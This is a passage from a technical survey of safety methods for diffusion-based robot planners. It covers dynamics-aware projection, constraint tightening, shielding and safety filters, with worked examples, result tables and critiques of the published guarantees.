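The multiplier methods lost their advantage in the dynamic maze tests in *DiRecT*. Projected Diffusion, a primal–dual method and three SafeDiffuser versions all produced safe plans on the broader version of the problem, but the plans were much less safe when executed. Many of the paths left the learned maze layout and passed through walls. A correction can push a plan far enough from the training data that it runs into a wall while still satisfying the stated constraints.

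## Building the system's dynamics into the correction

A correction that moves planned states out of an obstacle helps only if the robot can reach the new states. Most of the projection methods above treat states and actions as separate numbers, so they can move a state without changing the action meant to lead to it. A robot that applies that action still follows the old path into the obstacle.

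In the Avoiding task, Römer and colleagues found that the remaining denoising steps did not repair this mismatch. With a projection that ignored the dynamics, the robot violated the new constraints about as often as with plain Diffuser.

The alternative is to put the dynamics model $f$ inside the correction. This gives up one of Diffuser's advantages, because someone now has to write or learn $f$, and any guarantee about the real robot depends on how accurate $f$ is.

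### Projecting onto trajectories the system can produce

Diffusion Predictive Control with Constraints (DPCC), the method of Römer and colleagues, adds the dynamics to the projection as an equality constraint:

$$\Pi_{\mathcal{Z}_f}(\tau) = \arg\min_{\tau'} \|\tau' - \tau\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad s'_k \in \mathbb{S},\quad a'_k \in \mathbb{A},\quad s'_{k+1} = f(s'_k, a'_k) \ \text{ for all } k$$

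Suppose a cart starts at position 0 and moves by $a_k$ at each step, so $s_{k+1} = s_k + a_k$. The model generates a plan in which the cart stands still, with states $(0, 0, 0)$ and actions $(0, 0)$, but a new constraint requires $s_1 \ge 1$. A projection without the dynamics returns states $(0, 1, 0)$ and leaves both actions at zero, so the cart never moves. With the dynamics, the projection returns states $(0, 1, 0.5)$ and actions $(1, -0.5)$. It also changes $s_2$ and both actions, and the cart can carry out the resulting plan.

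DPCC applies this projection at every denoising step, after adding the noise. In the Avoiding experiments, the state consists of the current and desired positions of the arm's tip, and the action is a velocity. The model $f$ adds velocity times the sampling interval to both positions and leaves out the low-level controller that moves the arm. This model is linear, which matters because the theorem relating projection to guidance needs a convex set of trajectories. A nonlinear $f$ usually makes that set non-convex, even when the safe states form a convex set.

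The planner also has to choose one of its four candidate plans. Picking at random can make the robot waver between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. Römer and colleagues propose two rules. One picks the plan closest to the one chosen at the previous time step. The other picks the plan that the projections changed least in total across all denoising steps, on the reasoning that this plan keeps the most of what the model learned.

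### Constraint tightening

DPCC also allows for the model error $w_t$, the gap between the real next state and $f(x_t, a_t)$. It assumes that this error never exceeds a known bound, $\|w_t\| \le \gamma$, and plans against a smaller safe set:

$$\tilde{\mathbb{S}} = \mathbb{S} \ominus \mathcal{B}_\gamma = \{\, s : \text{every point within distance } \gamma \text{ of } s \text{ lies in } \mathbb{S} \,\}$$

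If a wall is at 1.00 and $\gamma = 0.025$, the planner may place states only up to 0.975. For a round obstacle, tightening adds $\gamma$ to the radius. This margin depends only on the model error, whereas the margins needed for guidance depend on how strongly the learned model pulls towards the obstacle.

By the theorem, if the robot starts in $\mathbb{S}$, samples a plan from the tightened set at every time step and applies only its first action, then every state it reaches lies in $\mathbb{S}$. This holds because the plan starts at the measured state and obeys $f$, so its next state is $s_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t)$, which lies in $\tilde{\mathbb{S}}$. The real next state differs from it by $w_t$, whose norm is at most $\gamma$, so it lies in $\mathbb{S}$. The same argument then applies from the new state.

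The theorem as published also requires the plan's first state to lie in the tightened set. A robot that a disturbance has pushed to 0.99 is still safe but fails this requirement, because its plan starts from its measured state. The proof needs the margin only from the second state onwards, so a planner should exempt the first.

Römer and colleagues estimated $\gamma = 0.025$ from the largest error in 100 runs without constraints. This is not a strict bound, and those runs followed the demonstrated routes, while the new constraints send the arm away from them. Tightening the constraints still doubled DPCC's success rate in the Avoiding task.

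### How errors grow between replans

A margin of $\gamma$ is enough because DPCC replans after every action. A robot that executes several actions from one plan, for instance to save computation, accumulates error. Huang and colleagues give a bound for this. Let $\zeta$ be the largest one-step model error, which plays the role of $\gamma$, and let $L_f$ be the Lipschitz constant of the model, meaning the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. If $e_k$ is the distance between the real and the planned state after $k$ steps, then

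$$e_k \le \zeta + L_f\, e_{k-1}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad e_k \le \zeta \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} L_f^{\,i}$$

The first inequality adds the new error of the current step to the old error, which the dynamics may have stretched. With $\zeta = 0.025$, the bound gives the following margins:

| Steps since the last replan | $L_f = 0.9$ | $L_f = 1.0$ | $L_f = 1.1$ | $L_f = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
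| 1 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.048 | 0.050 | 0.053 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.086 | 0.100 | 0.116 | 0.203 |
| 8 | 0.142 | 0.200 | 0.286 | 1.231 |

If errors grow by a factor of 1.1 per step and the robot executes eight actions before replanning, the margin at the eighth step is about 0.29. With the wall at 1.00, the planned position at that step can be at most 0.71. If errors grow by a factor of 1.5 per step, the margin exceeds the whole distance to the wall.

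The table also shows that one margin for the whole plan is wasteful, since the first state needs a far smaller margin than the eighth. Model predictive control optimizes a short stretch of future motion, called the horizon, at every time step and applies only its beginning. To avoid this waste, researchers in that field let the margin grow along the horizon. *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2025) explains a variant in which the margin starts at zero, because the controller has just measured the state. The margin later levels off because a feedback law keeps steering the system back towards the plan.

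*Dynamic Constraint Tightening for Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Racing via Contraction Analysis* (2026) adds the size of the margin, $\sigma$, to the prediction model as an extra variable:

$$\dot\sigma = -(\beta - L)\,\sigma + f_\sigma$$

Here $\beta$ is the rate at which feedback shrinks deviations, $L$ bounds how fast the disturbance grows with the deviation, and $f_\sigma$ is the rate at which new error enters. If $\beta - L$ is 2 per second and $f_\sigma$ stays at 0.05 m/s, the margin settles at 2.5 cm.

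Lipschitz constants describe the worst case, so the margins they give are often too large to be useful. *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response* (2026) instead runs the learned model several steps ahead, compares its predictions with recorded data, and uses the observed errors to set a separate margin for each prediction step. The procedure isn't specific to buildings, but its guarantee is probabilistic.

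### When no safe plan exists

DPCC's theorem assumes that a plan in the tightened set exists at every time step. In the cart example, if the cart can move at most 0.5 per step, no allowed action reaches position 1 in one step, so the projection has no solution.

A robot can also reach a state with no allowed plan even though every plan along the way was valid. A car that travels at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop. If its plans have eight states, 0.1 seconds apart, each plan covers 0.7 seconds. With a wall 8 m ahead, a plan at full speed covers 7 m and breaks no constraint, but the car can no longer stop before the wall. Within a few steps, no allowed plan remains.

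The usual remedy in model predictive control is a terminal constraint, which requires the last planned state to lie in a set from which a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. This lets a designer prove that if a plan exists now, one will exist at the next step. DPCC has no such constraint. This hardly matters for the robot arm, because the arm moves at roughly the commanded velocity and can stop almost at once.

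The theorem also treats the projection as exact, which DPCC's general solver cannot guarantee when the constraints are non-convex.

In *D-SafeMPC*, Sayar, Daş and colleagues (2026) argue that a poor sample from the diffusion model can stop DPCC's solver from finding a feasible plan, especially among moving obstacles. Their planner combines guidance with projection to give the solver a better starting point. At each denoising step, it computes two gradients with respect to the actions. One raises the margin in a discrete-time barrier condition, with a weight that increases near obstacles, and the other steers the robot towards its goal.

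In the second half of the 20 denoising steps, the planner then passes the guided sample $\tilde\tau$ to a predictive controller that minimizes

$$\tfrac12 \tau^\top Q\,\tau - \tilde\tau^\top Q\,\tau$$

subject to the dynamics and the obstacle constraints. Sayar and colleagues describe the first term as a way to keep the variables from growing too large. For a symmetric $Q$, completing the square shows that the whole expression equals $\tfrac12(\tau-\tilde\tau)^\top Q(\tau-\tilde\tau)$ plus a constant, so this is DPCC's projection with a weighted distance. The published problem contains no tightening and assumes that the planner knows where every obstacle will be over the whole horizon. Guidance makes it likelier that the solver finishes with a safe plan but proves nothing about it. In tests against DPCC, the combination helped with moving obstacles but not with static ones.

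### Projecting one state at a time

Bouvier, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *DDAT*, concentrate on the dynamics alone. They start from the reachable set of a state, which contains every state that the robot can reach in one step:

$$\mathcal{R}(s_t) = \{\, f(s_t, a) : a \in \mathbb{A} \,\}$$

For most robots, the states reachable in one step from a given state form a very thin set. The four-legged robots tested have 37 state variables and 12 actions, so the reachable set has at most 12 dimensions in a 37-dimensional space. A diffusion model with even a small random error will almost never generate a state in it. The dynamics $f$ may be a black box, such as a physics simulator that returns the next state but no equations.

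Their basic projection works through the plan in chronological order:

1. Start at the measured state $s_0$.
2. Simulate one step from the current state with each extreme action, which means each corner of the box of allowed actions.
3. Take the convex hull of the resulting states as an approximation of the reachable set.
4. Replace the planned next state with the nearest point in the hull.
5. Move to that point and repeat from step 2 until the plan ends.

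The hull stays inside the reachable set only if the reachable set is convex. Convexity holds for smooth dynamics and short time steps but fails when a foot hits the ground, because the contact force changes abruptly. A projected state may then be unreachable. The number of corners doubles with each added action dimension, from 8 for Hopper to 4,096 for a robot with 12 motors.

A bigger problem is that the procedure looks only one step ahead. Suppose a cart is at rest at position 0, and the plan has it at rest at position 1 from the next step onwards. Its state is $(p, v)$, and one step with acceleration $a$ gives $p' = p + v$ and $v' = v + a$. From $(0, 0)$ the cart can reach only states of the form $(0, a)$. The closest of these to the planned state $(1, 0)$ is $(0, 0)$, so the projection sets $a = 0$. The same happens at every later step, so the cart never moves. Projecting the whole trajectory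 at once, as DPCC does, would make the cart accelerate and then brake. Bouvier and colleagues show a similar failure on Hopper, where the projected path diverges even though the robot could follow a trajectory close to the sampled one.

One of several proposed repairs adds a reference trajectory to the projection. The planner then minimizes $\|\tilde s_{t+1} - c\| + \lambda\|s^{\text{ref}}_{t+1} - c\|$ over the points $c$ of the hull. The reference is the recorded trajectory during training, but no recording exists during planning, so the planner uses the sampled trajectory itself. As the algorithm is written, the two distances are then identical, and the reference multiplies the objective by $1 + \lambda$ but does not change the nearest point.

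The other repairs make the diffusion model predict actions as well as states. The planner can shrink the box of actions to a small region around the predicted action, which makes the search more precise. It can also discard the predicted state and simulate the predicted action, so that the next state is $f(s_t, \tilde a_t)$. The most developed version uses both predictions. It simulates the action, measures how far the result falls from the predicted state, and passes this difference to a small network that adjusts the action:

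$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t,\ \tilde a_t + \delta a_t), \qquad \delta a_t = \pi_\theta\big(\tilde s_{t+1} - f(s_t, \tilde a_t)\big)$$

The resulting trajectory obeys $f$ exactly and needs no convexity, though the adjusted action must still respect the motor limits.

Bouvier and colleagues also build the projection into training. Ordinarily, the network learns to turn a noisy trajectory back into the recorded one. They project the network's output before computing the loss, so the loss measures the distance between the projected trajectory and the recording. They expected this to prepare the network for the projections applied during planning. Projecting an array that is still mostly noise makes the loss huge, so they project every transition only when the noise is below a low threshold. Between that threshold and a higher one, they project each transition with a probability that falls linearly to zero.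 In their tests, training with projections gave no clear benefit over using them only when planning.

DDAT does not enforce obstacle constraints. The planner samples a batch of trajectories and keeps the one that satisfies the known state constraints for longest, but this does not guarantee that the chosen trajectory satisfies them throughout. The method provides dynamic consistency under the assumption of a perfect simulator, and a safety method is still needed to enforce the state constraints.

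### Driving the consistency error to zero during sampling

SAD-Flower, the method of Huang and colleagues, enforces safety, admissibility and dynamic consistency together in a flow-matching planner. It replaces DPCC's general solver with a quadratic program at each sampling step. Like SafeDiffuser, it treats sampling as a system that a controller can steer:

$$\frac{d\tau_t}{dt} = v_\theta(\tau_t, t) + u_t$$

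Until a chosen time $T_0$ the control $u_t$ is zero and the model works undisturbed. From $T_0$ until $t = 1$, the planner computes the smallest $u_t$ that satisfies three kinds of condition:

$$\dot h^s_k \ge -\varphi(t)\,h^s_k, \qquad \dot h^a_k \ge -\varphi(t)\,h^a_k, \qquad \dot V \le -\varphi(t)\,V$$

The first two are barrier conditions, one for every planned state and one for every planned action. Each $h$ is a signed distance, positive inside the allowed set and negative outside. Its gradient always has length 1 where it exists, so the required correction does not blow up near the centre of an obstacle as it does in SafeDiffuser. The third uses a control Lyapunov function, a non-negative quantity that a controller forces down to zero. Here it adds up the squared consistency errors of the whole plan:

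$$V(\tau) = \tfrac12\left(d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_{H-1}^2\right)$$

where $d_k$ is the gap between planned state $k$ and the state that $f$ gives from the column before it. The third condition therefore ties the columns of the plan together. If a barrier moves state 12 out of an obstacle, the gaps between states 11 and 12 and between 12 and 13 both grow, and so does $V$. The planner then has to close the gaps by moving the neighbouring states and adjusting the actions, which counteracts local traps. All three conditions are linear in $u_t$, so the problem is a quadratic program. The planner does need the derivatives of $f$, either from a simulator that provides them or from a learned model.

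An ordinary Lyapunov condition, with a constant in place of $\varphi$, only makes the error shrink exponentially, and sampling ends at $t = 1$. Huang and colleagues therefore use a schedule that grows without limit:

$$\varphi(t) = \frac{c}{(1-t)^2}$$

Integrating the third condition gives

$$V(t) \le V(T_0)\,\exp\left(-c\left[\frac{1}{1-t} - \frac{1}{1-T_0}\right]\right)$$

The exponent goes to minus infinity as $t$ approaches 1, so the exponential decays to zero within the remaining sampling time. The same bound applies to the depth of any violation of the safe or admissible set. The main experiments use $c = 0.5$. With that value and, for illustration, $T_0 = 0.5$, at most 22 percent of the initial error remains at $t = 0.8$ and at most 2 percent at $t = 0.9$.

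Huang and colleagues' main theorem is that if the quadratic program has a solution at every moment from $T_0$ to 1, the finished trajectory is safe, admissible and dynamically consistent, whatever noise it started from. They support the assumption with two separate results. The barrier conditions can always be satisfied together, because each concerns a different state or action. The Lyapunov condition can be satisfied on its own if the derivatives of $f$ meet a rank condition.

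The second result holds more widely than stated. The last planned state appears in only one term of $V$, so the gradient with respect to that state is zero only if the last gap is zero. The state before it then appears in only one term that can still be nonzero, so that gap must be zero too, and so on back to the start. The gradient of $V$ is therefore zero only when $V$ is zero, with no rank condition, unless the planner also fixes the last state at a goal.

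Neither result covers all the conditions together. Huang and colleagues argue that conflicts arise only at isolated trajectories that sampling does not meet in practice, and the program always had a solution in their experiments. But the argument fails when no safe trajectory exists. The cart that must reach position 1 in one step but can move only 0.5 has no trajectory that meets all three requirements. If the program had a solution throughout, the theorem would guarantee such a trajectory, so the program must become unsolvable at some point for every starting noise. SAD-Flower therefore needs a safe plan to exist, just as DPCC does.

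The guarantee also assumes continuous time. With 100 equal steps and $c = 0.5$, the last step starts at $t = 0.99$, where $\varphi = 5000$, so over a step of 0.01 the condition requires a change 50 times the size of the remaining error. For a barrier, this overshoot is harmless because it puts the state deeper inside the safe set. For $V$, the step can overshoot zero and open a new gap. Huang and colleagues attribute the small inconsistencies that remain in their plans mainly to numerical integration.

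When $f$ is only approximate, they propose a robust barrier condition based on the error bound from the table above. Let $\xi$ be that bound, and let $L_h$ and $L_{\nabla h}$ limit how fast $h$ and its gradient change. The condition should read

$$\dot h^s_k \ge -\varphi(t)\big(h^s_k - L_h\,\xi\big) + \|u_t\|\,L_{\nabla h}\,\xi$$

The published version has the opposite sign in front of both terms that contain $\xi$. That would loosen the constraint, so the sign is probably a misprint. When $h$ is a signed distance, $L_h = 1$ and the first term drives the state to a distance $\xi$ inside the safe set. This is another form of DPCC's tightening, with a margin that covers many steps instead of one. The second term depends on the length of $u_t$, which turns the quadratic program into a slightly harder type of convex problem.

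### Rolling out a known model under a shield

Kim, Majd and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Model Predictive Diffusion with Shielding*, deal directly with the possibility that no safe plan will exist later on. Their planner, Safe MPD, belongs to a family called model-based diffusion, which has no trained network. The designer supplies the dynamics $f$ and a cost $J$, and the planner samples from a distribution that favours cheap trajectories:

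$$p_0(\tau) \propto e^{-J(\tau)/\lambda} \cdot \mathbf{1}[\tau \text{ obeys } f] \cdot \mathbf{1}[\tau \text{ is safe}]$$

At each denoising step the planner draws thousands of candidates around the current estimate, weights each by $p_0$ and averages them into $\bar\tau$. The update formula looks like an ordinary denoising step, but after substitution it reduces to

$$\tau^{i-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{i-1}}\;\bar\tau$$

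The new estimate is the rescaled weighted average. This method needs no demonstrations, but it brings back the hand-written cost function that diffusion planners were meant to avoid.

This basic form barely works because a random array of states and actions almost never obeys $f$, so nearly every candidate has weight zero. Safe MPD therefore keeps only each candidate's actions and simulates them from the current state, which makes every trajectory obey the model exactly.

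Safety comes from a shield that runs during this simulation. The designer provides a backup policy, such as braking to a halt, and a set $\mathcal{C}$ of safe states in which the policy can stay forever, such as standing still clear of obstacles. For each action in a candidate, the shield proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the next state that the action would produce.
2. From there, simulate the backup policy for $T_B$ steps.
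3. If all these states are safe and the last one lies in $\mathcal{C}$, accept the action.
4. Otherwise, discard the action and follow the backup policy for the rest of the horizon.

For example, suppose a car travelling at 8 m/s needs 8 m to stop, and a wall is 31 m ahead. The candidate trajectory keeps the speed constant, so each 0.25-second step covers 2 m. The shield accepts eleven steps, which leave 9 m. A twelfth would leave 7 m, too little to stop, so the car brakes instead and stops 1 m from the wall.

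The theorem guarantees that if the system starts in $\mathcal{C}$, the shielded trajectory stays safe at all future times, including after the plan ends. The proof is by induction. Each accepted action leads to a safe state from which the backup policy has a checked route to $\mathcal{C}$. When the shield rejects an action, the system is still at a state that passed this check earlier, so it can follow the backup policy's route. DPCC and SAD-Flower assume that a safe continuation exists, whereas Safe MPD finds one before it commits to each action.

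The shield runs inside the denoising loop, where it makes every candidate safe and consistent with the dynamics, so the weights depend only on cost and the planner wastes no samples. It runs once more after the last step because an average of safe trajectories may be unsafe.

Kim and colleagues tested the planner on simulated parking among 36 obstacles, running 100 trials per vehicle with 20,000 candidates and 100 denoising steps. The tractor-trailers must also avoid jackknifing. The penalty and guidance baselines use the same sampling scheme but no shield.

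| Vehicle | Penalty: success | Penalty: violations | Guidance: success | Guidance: violations | Safe MPD: success | Safe MPD: violations | Safe MPD: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car (bicycle model) | 100% | 0% | 89% | 4% | 100% | 0% | 0.32 s |
| Tractor-trailer, speed control | 64% | 36% | 51% | 43% | 100% | 0% | 0.58 s |
| Tractor-trailer, acceleration control | 81% | 19% | 80% | 20% | 98% | 0% | 1.63 s |

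The paper's claim of planning in under a second does not hold for the third vehicle. That vehicle cannot stop immediately, so the shield has to simulate a longer backup manoeuvre at every step. A projection baseline took 33 minutes on the car with only six obstacles, and exceeded the one-hour limit on both trailers. It solved a separate optimization problem for each of the 50 actions of each candidate at each denoising step, or 100 million per plan. DPCC projects four whole trajectories at a time, so the baseline's times are weak evidence of how long DPCC would take.

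The theorem predicts the zero violation rates, since the simulated vehicle and the model are the same. It has no counterpart to $\gamma$, and it assumes that motion between two safe states is safe, although a vehicle at 8 m/s covers 2 m in one time step. Finding a backup policy is easy for a vehicle that can stop, but much harder for a walking robot or a fixed-wing aircraft.

Simulating actions also makes it hard to end exactly at a goal, because the last state is whatever the actions produce. *PAD-TRO* (Chen and Paternain, 2025) combines model-based diffusion with a projection like DDAT's so that it can sample states directly and fix the last one at the goal. For each planned step, it simulates 250 random actions and replaces the planned next state with the closest result. Because each result is simulated, the projection needs neither a convex reachable set nor a solver. As described in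 the paper, however, the projection stops at the second-to-last state, so nothing ensures that the robot can make the final move to the goal.

PAD-TRO handles obstacles only through a cost, $\exp(-\kappa(d^2 - r^2))$, for a quadrotor at distance $d$ from the centre of an obstacle of radius $r$. In 100 simulated flights among 16 pillars, every plan obeyed the dynamics by the paper's measure, but only 78 percent were free of collisions.

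## Enforcing safety on the executed action

A safety filter corrects each action just before the robot executes it and leaves the plan unchanged. Its advocates reason that only the robot's actual motion can cause a collision, so only that motion needs a safety guarantee, and the planner may propose unsafe plans.

At every control step, a basic filter measures the state and solves the same quadratic program as the trolley controller described earlier, with the planner's action in place of the driver's command. The barrier condition again applies over planning time. Because the filter uses the measured state, it can respond to tracking errors that a correction of the plan would miss. It works with any planner, and it cannot create a local trap, because a real robot cannot jump. However, as with SafeDiffuser's lower-level controller, the designer needs a dynamics model and a barrier function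 that always leaves at least one action within the motors' limits.

Other filters don't need a hand-designed barrier function, but they take more computation. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes in advance the set of states from which the system can stay safe. Jang and colleagues point out that this computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At every control step, a predictive safety filter optimizes over a whole horizon, whereas a barrier filter optimizes a single action.

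### Keeping a stopping manoeuvre ready

Jung, Anthony and colleagues (2024), in *RAIL*, filter diffusion policies, which are relatives of diffusion planners that denoise a short sequence of actions instead of a sequence of states. Their filter never lets the robot start a motion unless it already has a safe way to stop afterwards. In the maze experiments, the policy generates 32 actions and the robot carries out 16 of them before the next batch. While the robot is moving, the filter checks the next batch:

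1. Predict the motion that the next 16 actions will produce, and check that the robot's body touches no obstacle at any moment of it.
2. From the end of that motion, search for a stopping manoeuvre that is also free of collisions.
3. If both checks succeed, approve the 16 actions and store the stopping manoeuvre.
4. Otherwise, carry out the stopping manoeuvre stored in the previous cycle.

RAIL's safety argument is the same induction as for the shield in Safe MPD. That shield runs inside the denoising loop and repairs every candidate, whereas RAIL checks a single finished plan and discards it if it fails. The policy keeps generating new plans while the robot slows down, and the robot resumes as soon as one passes.

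The collision check covers the motion between planned states as well as the states themselves. For each short time interval, the filter bounds how far every joint can turn, given its planned speed and a maximum acceleration. It then computes a volume that contains every position the arm could take within those bounds. The volume is larger than necessary, so the filter may reject some safe plans. The maximum acceleration is taken from the demonstrations, with a small margin added, and the guarantee fails if the robot exceeds it.

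Jung and colleagues tested the filter in two mazes and on a simulated arm that moves a can between obstacles.

| Task | Method | Reached the goal | Reached it with no violation | Average time steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | Diffusion policy | 100% | 15% | 278 |
| Medium maze | Policy with guidance | 100% | 18% | 285 |
| Medium maze | Stopping planner alone | 58% | 58% | 692 |
| Medium maze | RAIL | 97% | 97% | 310 |
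| Large maze | Diffusion policy | 100% | 15% | 470 |
| Large maze | Policy with guidance | 100% | 18% | 448 |
| Large maze | Stopping planner alone | 49% | 49% | 921 |
| Large maze | RAIL | 95% | 95% | 532 |
| Can | Diffusion policy | 78% | 58% | 723 |
| Can | RAIL | 68% | 68% | 1,385 |

The maze policies look especially unsafe because Jung and colleagues deliberately trained them on data that included collisions with the walls. On the more realistic can task, the filter raised the rate of safe successes by 10 points, but it lowered the overall success rate by the same amount and almost doubled the time. The policy had learned to push clutter aside, so it kept generating plans that the filter rejected.

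The filter's effect also varied between trained policies. Across eight diffusion policies that ran 16 actions per batch, it changed the rate of safe success by −14 to +10 points. With eight actions per batch, it raised the rate for every policy, by 4 to 16 points.

RAIL assumes that obstacles stay still. It also has to predict what the policy will observe at the end of each batch, because the next plan must be ready by then. This is easy for joint angles and object positions but hard for camera images.

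### Braking along the planned path

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* that ordinary safety filters push the robot into situations missing from the policy's training data, because the demonstrations were recorded without a filter. The policy's next actions are then unreliable. The paper's path-consistent safety filter (PACS) therefore changes only the robot's speed along its path.

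Slowing down must not look unusual to the policy either, so its inputs are camera images and joint angles, without any velocities. A slow robot then gives the policy the same inputs as a fast one at the same place. The filter works as follows:

1. Add up the planned joint movements to get a list of waypoints.
2. Compute the fastest trajectory through these waypoints that respects the limits on joint speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).
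3. Every millisecond, compute the space that the robot could occupy during its next short step and a braking manoeuvre along the same path. Compute also the space that a nearby person could reach in that time.
4. If the two spaces do not overlap, take the step. Otherwise, brake along the path by following the last manoeuvre that passed the check.

The calculation allows for sensor delay and bounded measurement and tracking errors, and it assumes known limits on a person's speed and acceleration.

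For tasks that require contact, such as taking a block from someone's hand, the filter permits an overlap if the robot's kinetic energy stays below an injury threshold. The threshold is 0.265 joules for a hand that can move away, 0.014 joules for a hand that the robot could clamp, and 0.001 joules for an eye. For an arm with an effective moving mass of 4 kg, these are speeds of about 36, 8 and 2 cm/s. Where contact isn't allowed, the robot must stop completely before a person could reach it. The person can still walk into the stationary arm, and the filter counts that contact as safe.

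Römer and colleagues ran three tasks on a real arm near a person or a model face, with 30 runs for each combination of task and policy. Without the filter, the robot was in an unsafe state 56 percent of the time and completed 79 percent of the runs. With the filter, they measured no violations, and the robot completed 80 percent of the runs.

They also compared PACS with a barrier-function filter that can push the arm off its path. In a sorting task on the real arm, PACS succeeded 80 percent of the time and the barrier filter 43 percent. The recorded paths support their explanation, since the barrier filter often moved the arm outside the region that the demonstrations covered, and the policy had difficulty bringing it back.

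The simulated comparison is less convincing. With a ball moving across the table, the barrier filter succeeded in 4 percent of runs on average, compared with 69 percent for PACS under the no-contact rule. The barrier filter failed in all 200 runs on two of the three tasks, so it may have been a poor fit for them.

PACS also reduces success in simulation more than its main comparison suggests. The policy's success rate was 70 percent with the filter switched off, almost the same as with it on, but 91 percent with its usual controller, which follows the planned hand positions directly. PACS needs commands for individual joints, and Römer and colleagues attribute most of the loss on the hardest task to converting hand positions into joint commands.

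Braking helps when the obstacle will move away. If a fixed obstacle blocked its path, the robot would stop there, and nothing would lead the policy to propose another route. To find a way around, the policy would need a description of the constraint as an input. Römer and colleagues explain that this is why they designed the filter for moving obstacles.

### Keeping a car on its planned path

*PC-Diffuser* objects to both PACS and RAIL because a car that brakes hard in dense traffic may be dangerous, even though a stationary robot arm is usually harmless. Its own method computes a new speed for every step of the plan instead of switching to an emergency stop.

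Its design follows from three requirements. The certificate should cover the car's motion as it tracks the plan, not only the waypoints. That motion should come from a consistent vehicle model, and the correction should change the planned path as little as possible. A predictive controller with barrier constraints can meet the first two requirements and still swerve into the oncoming lane, as happened in one of the paper's test scenes.

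The barrier function measures the distance between vehicles more precisely than a circle around each car would. It represents each car by a line segment from the middle of its front end to the middle of its rear end, and computes

$$h = \min_{p \in S_{\text{ego}},\ q \in S_{\text{other}}} \|p - q\| - d_{\text{safe}}$$

where $S_{\text{ego}}$ and $S_{\text{other}}$ are the segments of the controlled car and its neighbour. All points within a fixed distance of a segment form a capsule, hence the name capsule distance. Take two cars, each 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, side by side in lanes whose centres are 3.5 m apart. A circle that encloses a whole car has a radius of about 2.4 m, so the two circles overlap and the cars seem to collide. The segments are 3.5 m apart, which leaves a gap of 1.7 m after subtracting half of each car's width.

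The filter goes through the planned waypoints in order:

1. A linear–quadratic regulator, a standard tracking controller, computes the acceleration and steering that would follow the remaining waypoints.
2. The filter keeps this steering and finds the speed closest to the planned one that satisfies the barrier condition for every relevant neighbour.
3. A bicycle model, which treats the car as having one front and one rear wheel, moves the car forward by one time step.

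With the steering fixed, the barrier changes at a rate proportional to the speed, $\dot h = c\,v$, where $c$ depends on the car's position, heading and steering angle. The condition $c\,v \ge -\alpha(h)$ does not limit the speed if the car is not approaching its neighbour ($c \ge 0$). If the car is approaching, the speed must satisfy $v \le \alpha(h)/|c|$.

Standing still always satisfies this condition, since $v = 0$ gives $\dot h = 0$. The paper's feasibility theorem relies on this, so the filter should always have a permitted speed. But the argument has two gaps. First, the formula for $\dot h$ counts only the change in distance that the car itself causes. If another vehicle drives towards the car, $h$ falls even when $v = 0$. Second, the theorem assumes the car can choose its speed freely. Stopping from 10 m/s in a single step of 0.1 seconds would take a deceleration of 100 m/s², roughly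 ten times what good brakes can deliver. The implementation also adds slack variables to the barrier conditions, which would be unnecessary if a permitted speed always existed.

The capsule distance is also not differentiable everywhere. Its gradient exists where a single pair of points is closest, and the paper's proof treats parallel segments as a rare exception. But cars side by side in neighbouring lanes are nearly parallel much of the time. When they are parallel, turning one car slightly in either direction brings one of its ends closer to the other car, so the distance as a function of heading has a corner there.

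Unlike PACS and RAIL, PC-Diffuser runs its filter inside the denoising loop. At each denoising step, it takes the network's current estimate of the clean trajectory $\hat\tau^0$, filters it to get $\hat\tau^*$, and adds noise again:

$$\tau^{i-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{i-1}}\;\hat\tau^* + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{i-1}}\;\hat\epsilon + \sigma_i z, \qquad \hat\epsilon = \frac{\tau^i - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}\;\hat\tau^*}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}}$$

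Here $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise, and $\hat\epsilon$ is the noise that would turn the corrected trajectory into the current array. The later denoising steps can then adjust the plan to the correction, for example by planning to yield at a junction instead of braking halfway through a turn. To avoid excessive caution, the filter considers only neighbours whose predicted path comes close to the car's, and it keeps each neighbour it includes for the rest of the denoising run.

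The certificate therefore covers a motion predicted from the bicycle model and the network's forecasts of other drivers. In a set of simulated traffic scenes where the unfiltered planner always collided, the filtered planner still collided in about 10 percent.

### Generating one state per physical step

PC-Diffuser needs a separate tracking model because denoising steps and physical steps are different things. SafeStreamingFlow, the planner of Jang and colleagues, makes them the same. A network $F_\theta$ gives the velocity at which the system's state should change, and each sampling step produces the next state in time:

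$$\hat x_{k+1} = x_k + \Delta t\, F_\theta(x_k,\ k\Delta t \mid x_{\text{start}}, x_{\text{goal}})$$

The velocity field in this method moves the robot from its current state to its next one, whereas in ordinary flow matching it turns noise into a finished trajectory. Training adds a little noise around each demonstration and teaches the network to follow the demonstration and return to it from nearby states. Because the method doesn't start from noise, a fixed start and goal give a single plan. Shifting the start slightly at random restores some variety. In one maze, 50 shifted starts led to 43 plans on one side of a wall and seven on the other.

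A network given both position and velocity learns to ignore the goal and predict the next position by extending the current velocity, which is nearly always right in the training data. Jang and colleagues prevent this by splitting the network in two. One part predicts the next position without using the velocity, and the other predicts the next velocity from the current state and the predicted position. In the Large maze, this change raised the share of closed-loop runs that reached the goal from about 6 to 90 percent, before they added any filter.

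A proportional–derivative controller then turns the predicted state $(\hat p_{k+1}, \hat v_{k+1})$ into an action:

$$u_k^{\text{PD}} = K_p(\hat p_{k+1} - p_k) + K_v(\hat v_{k+1} - v_k)$$

The safety filter replaces $u_k^{\text{PD}}$ with the closest allowed action that satisfies a barrier condition. In closed-loop operation, the robot moves, measures its new state and feeds it to the network for the next step.

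### High-order barrier conditions

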